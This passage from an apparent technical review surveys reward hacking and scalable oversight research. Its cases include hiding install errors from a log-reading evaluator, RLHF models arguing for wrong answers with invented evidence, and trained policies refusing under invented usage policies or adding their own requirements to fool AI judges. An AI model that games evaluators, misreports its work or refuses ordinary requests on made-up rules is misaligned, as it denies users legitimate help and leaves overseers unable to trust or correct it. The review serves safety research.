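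The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The curves that fitted the gold score $R$ were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that govern the early gain and the later loss, respectively. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

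Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size, so a larger reward model made the early gains last longer without making them steeper. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

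A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute the fall to optimization taking the policy outside the range of outputs on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will score longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't help. Errors unrelated to quality would not be enough to cause a fall. If true quality and the proxy's error were independent and normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in score would be a real gain in quality, however strong the optimization.

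Correcting errors of this sort requires fresh labels. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split a run into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and the team had tested neither assumption. They also acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the evaluator's own mistakes, and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball.

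Later studies found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fit their results, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimization in RLHF, in these direct methods and in the selection of answers after training.

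Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data, and Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. For $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they argue that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

In this reasoning, training is a choice among answers whose quality is normally distributed. The expected quality of the best of $N$ answers grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, and $M$ comparisons can give information about at most $2M$ answers. Once the policy's distance $K$ from the starting model exceeds roughly $\log M$, the policy has moved further than the labels can guide it.

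To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each could achieve. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that result hardly distinguishes the two. Tests on the larger reward models favoured the square root. They used best-of-$n$ selection and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, and left human labels and actual policy training to future work.

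### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the reward model fits the evaluator's judgments perfectly and every error is the evaluator's. It assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who knows which outcomes are desirable but sees only part of what the policy did. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and judges each attempt by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then trains the policy to maximize how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator on average.

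In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can stop after installing the drivers, or it can try to install CUDA and either log or hide any error. If the log shows only the driver installation, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error.

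Installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11 points, and installing only the drivers is worth 1. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4 if the assistant logs the error and −5 if it hides the error. The table gives the expected value of each choice in two situations. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows only the drivers.

| Situation | Choice | True value | Value to the evaluator |
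|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs 50% of the time; suspicion 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| | Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| CUDA installs 10% of the time; suspicion 90% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
| | Install, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| | Install, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the best choice is to install CUDA and log errors, but hiding the errors looks better to the evaluator. If the log shows only the driver installation, the evaluator thinks it quite possible that the assistant stopped there, which is better than a visible failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate it more. Their definition doesn't require the policy to intend to deceive.

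In the second situation CUDA will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But the suspicious evaluator takes a short log as a sign of a hidden failure. Trying and visibly failing looks better to this evaluator than stopping, so training favours it. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a policy gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the truly best policy does not look best. A policy's average apparent value minus its average true value equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so this difference grows. That can happen only if the overestimate rises, the underestimate falls, or both.

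With these point values, the assistant hides errors in the first situation unless the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6, about 83%. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the policy switched at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated. More suspicion doesn't always help, because it causes the problem in the second situation. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy and the environment exactly would not be misled on average, but Lang and colleagues consider such a reasoner unrealistic. Explicitly modeling what the evaluator believes corrected some of their simulated cases but not all.

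### Human judges after RLHF

Human evaluators may see the whole output but lack the time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for such evaluators to catch. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

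Thirty-five people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers in the reading task, and 10 students with programming experience judged programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, which they could run on tests of their own. Correct judgements earned them more money. They judged outputs on 250 questions per task and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

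The reading model was trained in two separate runs, each against a different reward model. One reward model was built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI systems. The team had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because the judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

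| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

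The judges approved more outputs after RLHF, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In one of the reading runs, the judges did worse than chance. They had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the run, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

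The reading model got better at supporting wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence and internally consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people look for first. Its wrong programs often passed all the tests a judge had written, although the model had never seen those tests.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled judges far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, but it doesn't show how much of the reward's error came from the people who labeled the training data. These labelers were not the judges in the final test, and those who labeled the reading arguments had no time limit. Still, if the reward model's only problem had been that it fit the labels poorly, new human judges should have rejected the outputs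 that exploited its errors. They approved more of them, so the judges and the reward model shared at least some weaknesses.

Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters and chose to give the judges short time limits. They did not test judges with more skill or different amounts of time, so the error rates can't be used to predict how a careful expert would do. The time limits are realistic, however, for much of the feedback that companies collect from the public.

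### Reasoning models as judges

Both kinds of error appear in Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiment with AI judges. The evaluator that labelled the training data also scored the trained policies, so the team could see whether a policy fooled only the reward model or the evaluator too.

The reward models that scored without reasoning showed the fitting error that Gao and colleagues had measured. With a larger reward model, the evaluator's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall either.

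Agreement with the evaluator on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit a reward model. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that reasoned before scoring reached 89.3. A 14-billion-parameter model that scored immediately, but used a list of criteria written by the evaluator, reached 89.7. Policies trained against the larger model still exploited it, while the evaluator's ratings of policies trained against the smaller one kept improving. Likewise, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the evaluator's written reasoning and an 8-billion-parameter model that developed its own reasoning both scored about 86, but the evaluator rated highly only the policies trained against the smaller model.

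Liu and colleagues found that these high ratings came from the evaluator's error. The policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps, and then the evaluator's scores rose sharply. They read more than 100 outputs from one policy and found refusals based on invented usage policies throughout. They rewrote the evaluator's instructions several times to target these refusals, but the evaluator still missed them.

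In another run, the reward model compared two answers at a time. The policy learned to add its own requirements to the user's request and then satisfy them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark down the other answer for ignoring them. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 86.2% on the hard-prompt section of Arena-Hard-V2, while OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 86.8%.

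Gao and colleagues considered the models of 2022 too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their smooth curves might break down once models could. The sudden jump in Liu and colleagues' runs looks like such a break. It came when the reward model predicted the evaluator better, which let the policy find outputs that fooled both the reward model and the evaluator.

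## Recursive reward modeling

Some outputs are too difficult for people to evaluate without help. A program in machine code may be too technical to judge, a corporate network may be too complex, and the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem may take years to appear. For these tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which the user trains helper models on simpler tasks that people can judge, then uses them to judge the harder task.

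The user first trains a policy $A_1$ by ordinary reward modeling, using unaided judgements. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate the outputs of a second policy, $A_2$, and in general $A_{k-1}$ helps evaluate $A_k$. A helper might gather background information, summarize large amounts of data, solve a subproblem that the user has split off, or interpret the internal workings of $A_k$'s network. Helping to evaluate a task is different from doing it, so the user has to train the helper specifically to assist with evaluation.

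Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams. As $k$ grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to the helpers. In practice, developers might train all the policies at the same time, and might even use copies of one model in different roles.

### A fantasy novel and its helpers

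The main example in the 2018 proposal is a policy that writes fantasy novels. Without help, the user would have to read every novel in full. If a novel takes 12 hours to read, 10,000 comparisons between two novels would take 240,000 hours, or about 120 years of full-time work.

An assistant therefore takes over parts of the evaluation. It summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, summarises character development, and assesses how well the prose flows. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires far less text, and most educated people could do any of them.

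The user trains the assistant for each job by reward modeling. To train the one that assesses prose, the user might read a page, compare two assessments of it and pick the more accurate one. The user trains a reward model on many such choices, then trains the assistant against it. Plot summaries are harder to judge, because checking one seems to require reading the novel. The user could add a level by first training a model to summarise single chapters, which a person can check quickly, and then using the chapter summaries to judge summaries of the whole plot. The novelist would then be the third policy in the chain, after the chapter and plot summarisers.

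Leike and colleagues leave the user to combine the partial assessments. In the simplest version, the user reads the assistant's reports on two novels and picks the better novel. A reward model for novels learns from these choices in the usual way, so the user needs the assistant only when labeling.

A formula can also combine the helpers' evaluations. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model that searches for sources and writes long answers. A language model marks each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item in a weighted list of criteria, and a formula combines the marks into a single reward. For the novel, suppose plot has a weight of 4, characters 3, prose 2 and spelling 1. Novel A gets full marks except for 0.5 on characters, so it scores 8.5 out of 10. Novel B gets full marks except for 0.5 on plot, so it scores 8. A third novel, copied from a forgotten book, could score 10 because none of the helpers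 checks for originality.

### Oversight built from reward learning

Every helper in this scheme is a policy trained against a reward model. The novelist's reward depends on judgements that the user made with the assistant's help, and the assistant's reports depend on the reward models used to train it. Recursive reward modeling can therefore fail in the same ways as other reward learning. If the reward model for plot summaries favoured summaries that read smoothly, the assistant may leave out a hole in the plot and lead the user to prefer a novel that has one. RLHF had a similar effect in the reading experiment described earlier, where it taught a model to argue more convincingly for wrong answers. In recursive reward modeling, the misled user also labels the training data for the next model.

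To use recursive reward modeling on a hard task, a developer must first get reward modeling to work on easier ones. The scheme still needs a good evaluator at the lowest level, but only for tasks that a person can judge unaided. At higher levels, the quality of evaluation depends on how well good judgement carries over from each level to the next.

### What a second level adds in the complexity analogy

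The analogy with complexity theory described ordinary reward modeling as a search for some $x$ that makes $\varphi(x)$ true. Adding a helper gives a statement with two quantifiers:

$$\exists x\; \forall y\;\; \varphi(x,y).$$

In words, there is some $x$ such that $\varphi(x,y)$ holds for every $y$. Policy $A_2$ proposes $x$, the helper $A_1$ responds with a $y$, and the user judges the pair.

For example, let $x$ be a program, $y$ an input, and $\varphi(x,y)$ the statement that the program handles the input correctly. If the input is 40 bits long, there are about a trillion possible inputs, far too many for the user to check. The helper looks for one input on which the program fails, and the user checks only that one. If the program fails on it, the helper earns a high reward and $A_2$ earns a low one. Ideally, this training produces a helper that finds a failure whenever there is one, and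 a policy that writes programs with no failures.

This lets the user evaluate claims such as "this program has no security hole", which have no short proof in general. But the user's confidence then depends on the helper's search. The claim covers every input $y$, and a trained helper tries only some of them. If it finds no bad input, the program may be correct or the helper may have missed one.

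A third level could add a model that defends the program by showing that a reported failure isn't real. Each further level adds another quantifier. Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, and they take this to suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. However, the analogy depends on the user being able to judge $\varphi(x,y)$ correctly at the end. That is reasonable for a program with a clear specification, but nobody has a $\varphi$ that defines what makes a novel good.

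### When the recursion works

Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps the user judge. Otherwise, the user will have as much trouble evaluating the helper as evaluating the policy. Leike and colleagues expect this condition to hold wherever evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

The decomposition also has to cover every aspect of the task that matters. If the user forgets one, the new policy may change it in any direction that raises the score, as with the copied novel. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a list of aspects and another point out what is missing, and also judging the list by its results in the real world. The first check works only if the second model notices the omission, and real-world results may reveal it too late if the effects are slow or irreversible.

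Finally, errors must not accumulate from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues call this an important open question. They argue that if the errors stay within bounds, one could show by induction that the whole chain is aligned, because the first policy is aligned and each aligned policy helps to produce another. But induction needs a property that is preserved at every step, and being correct 95% of the time may not be.

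If each level independently preserves a correct judgement 95% of the time, and errors are never corrected, then $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of correct judgements remain correct after five levels and 36% after 20. For 95% to remain correct after five levels, each level would have to preserve about 99%.

Now suppose that each level also corrects a wrong judgement with probability $f$. If $c_k$ is the share of judgements that are correct after level $k$, then

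$$c_{k+1} = 0.95\,c_k + f\,(1-c_k),$$

and over many levels the share settles at $f/(0.05+f)$.

| Wrong judgements corrected at each level | Correct after 5 levels | Correct after 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 36% |
| 20% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |

Any steady rate of correction stops the decline, but the share of correct judgements depends on how corrections compare with new errors. The share settles at 90% only if each level is nine times as likely to correct a wrong judgement as to spoil a right one, which requires $f$ to be 45%. It settles at 95% only if $f$ is also 95%. A level that good is right 95% of the time whatever it receives from below, so the lower levels do not improve its accuracy. Strong error correction therefore requires evidence that did not come through the chain, such as the original document, a test run or an observed result.

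Leike and colleagues mention ensembles, which combine the judgements of several models, as one way to reduce errors. If three helpers at each level are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote preserves 99.3% of correct judgements per level and about 96% over five levels. If all three learned the same mistakes from the same labels, about 77% survive five levels, the same as with a single helper.

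Even the 95% may be too optimistic once training starts, because each new policy learns to produce whatever its assisted evaluator overrates. Adding more levels may not help people either. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), people's accuracy on mathematics questions rose when they could read one level of AI critique and fell when a second was added.

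### Iterated amplification and debate

Recursive reward modeling is a version of iterated amplification, which Christiano and others described in 2018. A person uses the current model to answer questions that would be too hard for either alone, and the next model learns to give those answers directly. For instance, to estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert might ask for the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long shops store them. A model could learn to break down questions in the same way.

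In recursive reward modeling, the user splits up the evaluation and doesn't have to demonstrate the task. Leike and colleagues think imitating expert reasoning might produce systems that are easier to understand and trust, but it might not be economically competitive.

In debate, two copies of a model argue about a question and a person decides which one made truer and more useful statements. Each debater acts as a helper by pointing out flaws in the other's statements. The method assumes that it is easier for a model to tell the truth than to lie.

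### Summarizing whole books

The closest large implementation came from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces. The same model summarised each piece, then groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

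The model was trained in the same stages as InstructGPT, first by imitating summaries that labelers had written and then by RLHF on labelers' comparisons. To judge a higher-level summary, labelers read the model's lower-level summaries instead of the book. Wu and colleagues consider this a form of recursive reward modeling, if the lower-level summaries are seen as a way to help people evaluate the higher-level ones.

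Splitting book summarization into smaller tasks saved a lot of labor. A labeler needed more than 13 hours to read and summarize a full book, over 50 times as long as for one of the smaller tasks. Labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 full books in the time needed for 100,000 labels on the smaller tasks.

For the final test, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received those scores too, but were much better on average. At 175 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reward model also clearly beat one trained only to imitate the written examples.

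Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. The model made some errors because it saw only a small part of the book. For example, when a man in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, the model reported a proposal of marriage. A theme that builds through small details can also disappear, because no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary.

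Whole-book summaries received much lower ratings than summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from lower levels. Labelers also agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor lower-level summaries made the training labels noisier. However, more training on the lowest level generally improved summaries at the next one, as the recursive scheme requires.

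Training on the higher levels was disappointing. A policy trained only on the first group of pieces and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

Labelers in the experiment also judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which at higher levels meant other summaries, so a faithful summary of a mistaken one counted as good. Wu and colleagues write that letting labelers consult the book might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but that it would have complicated the software and the labelers' task, and the models could not read enough text at once. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the method works when evaluators can consult the source.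 They do show that people can usefully train a model on a task too long for them to check directly.

### Judges and critics that train later models

By 2025, developers were regularly using trained judges to train other models, but often with only one level of judges. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how developers trained a judge on a fixed set of preferences, then froze it and used it to reward a model called CompassMax-V3-Thinking. In a summarization experiment, *Critique-RL* (2025) used a reward model to train a critic, which earned rewards for scoring summaries similarly to the reward model. The critic's comments then helped improve the summaries, but no person used the critic to judge a harder task.

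*Rationale Matters* (2026) comes closer to rewarding a helper for being helpful. A model that judges answers about images writes a list of criteria, and a second, frozen model tries to pick the preferred answer using only that list. The judge earns part of its reward when the second model succeeds. In Leike and colleagues' scheme, the user would take the second model's place.

Other systems improve the judge and the policy together. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains a policy jointly with the model that writes the criteria for grading it. The survey also describes Baichuan M2, a medical system whose rewards still depend on human standards because they draw on medical records, conversations and written criteria.

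*AudioRSI* (2026) trains models to reason about sound, using copies of the same model as the policy and the critic. The critic compares several lines of reasoning, and its preferences add to a reward for the correct final answer. The model is therefore trained in a loop on its own judgments, without a simpler task that a person could judge. The known answers keep the policy accurate, but they can't be used to check whether the critic prefers the right reasoning when the final answers are equally correct.

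*Reward Engine* (2026) adds explicit error correction. It tests an evaluator against counterexamples, accepts a repair only if the evaluator still passes the cases collected so far, and freezes the evaluator before use. This catches mistakes that the counterexamples expose, but others can remain.

Among these systems, DeepSeek's model for writing mathematical proofs most resembles the 2018 proposal. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing flaws that didn't exist, so experts also graded the verifier's reports, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward raised the average quality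 of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the verifier scored proofs.

The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof-writing policy. As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder for human experts to find, so the team had the verifier produce several reports on each new proof to help them label it. The team then trained a better verifier on those labels. At this stage the procedure was close to recursive reward modeling, because the verifier helped people produce the labels that trained its successor.

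In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human labelling with an automated process. The verifier wrote many reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier checked the problems they listed. A proof received a low score if enough reports with that score passed the check, and full marks if no report contained a confirmed problem. The team discarded unclear cases or set them aside for experts. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. Experts also graded the finished model's best proofs and credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

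Repeated checking works well against mistakes that the verifier sometimes catches. If each report has a 20% chance of identifying a flaw, independently of the others, 16 reports will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises a kind of flaw, more reports don't help. The flawed proof receives full marks, and the next verifier is trained on that label to treat the proof as correct. Only a check from outside the loop, such as an expert reading a sample of the proofs, could reveal the mistake.

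## How well assisted evaluators judge stronger models

To measure whether help makes an evaluator more reliable, researchers need a task where they know the right answers and the evaluator does not. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which uses a task that a model can do better than non-experts but worse than experts. Without help from the experts, the non-experts question or train the model to try to get reliable work from it. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check how well they did.

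Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated research and uninformed online posts. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. A method that works here might also work on a model that outperforms every expert, where nobody could check the result.

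### People with a chat assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other answered questions about 5,000-word stories from the QuALITY dataset and had five minutes per question, which is too little time to read the story.

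| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People assisted by the model did better than either people or the model alone, but fell well short of the experts. Participants answering the exam questions found it useful to ask the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. They also checked whether the model was consistent by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation between questions.

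The results come from four people per task, on 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who had done better alone than the model. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which would be impossible in the situation the experiment imitates. On the exam questions, help raised average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised accuracy. Even the answers the group was most confident in were wrong 19% of the time. The team measured the assisted answers but did not train a model on them.

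### Deferring to the model

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

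Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone scores 55% and the model alone scores 60%. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest, the pair scores 76%. These scores are close to the real results, although the person never evaluates anything the model writes. If a later model knows everything the person knows, the pair does no better than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues note that this strategy does not explain the gains on the story questions.

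They then ran two experiments on subjects that most participants knew little about: medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after talking to a chat model. The model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Talking to it raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time.

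Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Across both groups, participants answered correctly 72 times despite a wrong answer from the model. In 20 of these cases, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants had noticed contradictions in its answers, pieced the right answer together from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was wrong but consistent.

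The other experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers from GPT-4. They knew that the answers were usually right, and had about 20 minutes to research each one online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. Legal, medical and language experts had judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help.

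After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. The effect persisted among the last 39 participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one claim in GPT-4's argument may have taken this as support for its conclusion. Confidence rose less in wrong answers than in right ones, so the research was of some use.

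A comparison group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them, at 90% and 88%, outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model, GPT-4o, on records of how these two people did their research, but this worked no better than asking the model directly. They did not use anyone's judgements to train a reward model. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), cautions that the null results apply to the simple kinds of help tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

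### Why accuracy is not enough for a reward

A participant who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time, but would be useless as a source of reward because right and wrong answers would receive the same reward. If a judge approves right answers with probability $a$ and wrong answers with probability $b$, the policy's expected reward is $a-b$ higher for a right answer than for a wrong one.

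For the person who accepts everything, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the difference is zero. Suppose another judge approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If three-quarters of the answers are right, this judge is also 75% accurate, since $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.75$, but being right raises the reward by 0.4. These two judges look the same in an experiment that reports only overall accuracy.

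One way to reduce deference is to withhold the model's conclusion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. Another way is to ask people only about cases where they are likely to help. In the fact-checking experiment of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was more accurate overall than a typical person but less accurate than people when its confidence was low. Developers could send those low-confidence cases to people, but people would then not check the answers that the AI rater got wrong with high confidence.

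### Critics

Christiano replied to Wentworth that people can confirm a flaw much more easily than they can find it. Two OpenAI projects tested whether models could find flaws for people. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, and in 2024 a team built CriticGPT, which looked for bugs in code written by a model. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. These results don't show what happens to a policy trained on people's judgements.

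Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but wrote outputs that were harder to criticise. Whether critics keep up with the policy depends on which of these effects grows faster.

### Debate and consultancy

A critic who only looks for flaws may miss an answer's strengths, whereas a debate gives the judge a case for each side. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Early experiments with people gave mixed results. Short debates did not help judges answer questions about a story they had not fully read. A later study found that debates between skilled people helped judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

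Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judge with weaker language models so they could test nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and consultants, and the judges ranged from a small open model, Gemma 7B, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. On others, such as mathematics and logic, everyone had the same information, but the debaters were more capable.

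Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That is a weak baseline, because a judge who trusts such a consultant will be wrong half the time. When only the debaters could read the article, most judges did better with debate than alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On text tasks where everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges worse.

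Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, as a policy in training would. The judge found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so the difference $a-b$ was close to zero. When a second model argued the other side, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. Accuracy did not improve when debates ran for more rounds or when debaters generated four arguments and submitted the most persuasive one.

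These experiments measured judges without training any models. The debaters had also been through RLHF that encouraged honesty, so they may have been unusually poor at defending false answers. A weak model may also be a poor stand-in for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states in its title a difference that would cause experiments with AI judges to underestimate how much debate helps people.

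### When a judge benefits from a critic

Elasky and colleagues asked why debate helps in some experiments but not in others. In their version, one model writes and defends a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge, which sees the whole problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which the model defends its solution without a critic.

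They measured judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. In the earlier example, the judge that approves everything scores about 0.43 and the more selective judge about 0.69, although both are 75% accurate. The table gives the change in macro-F1 when a critic joins in. It also shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the other models had written.

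| Debaters and judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
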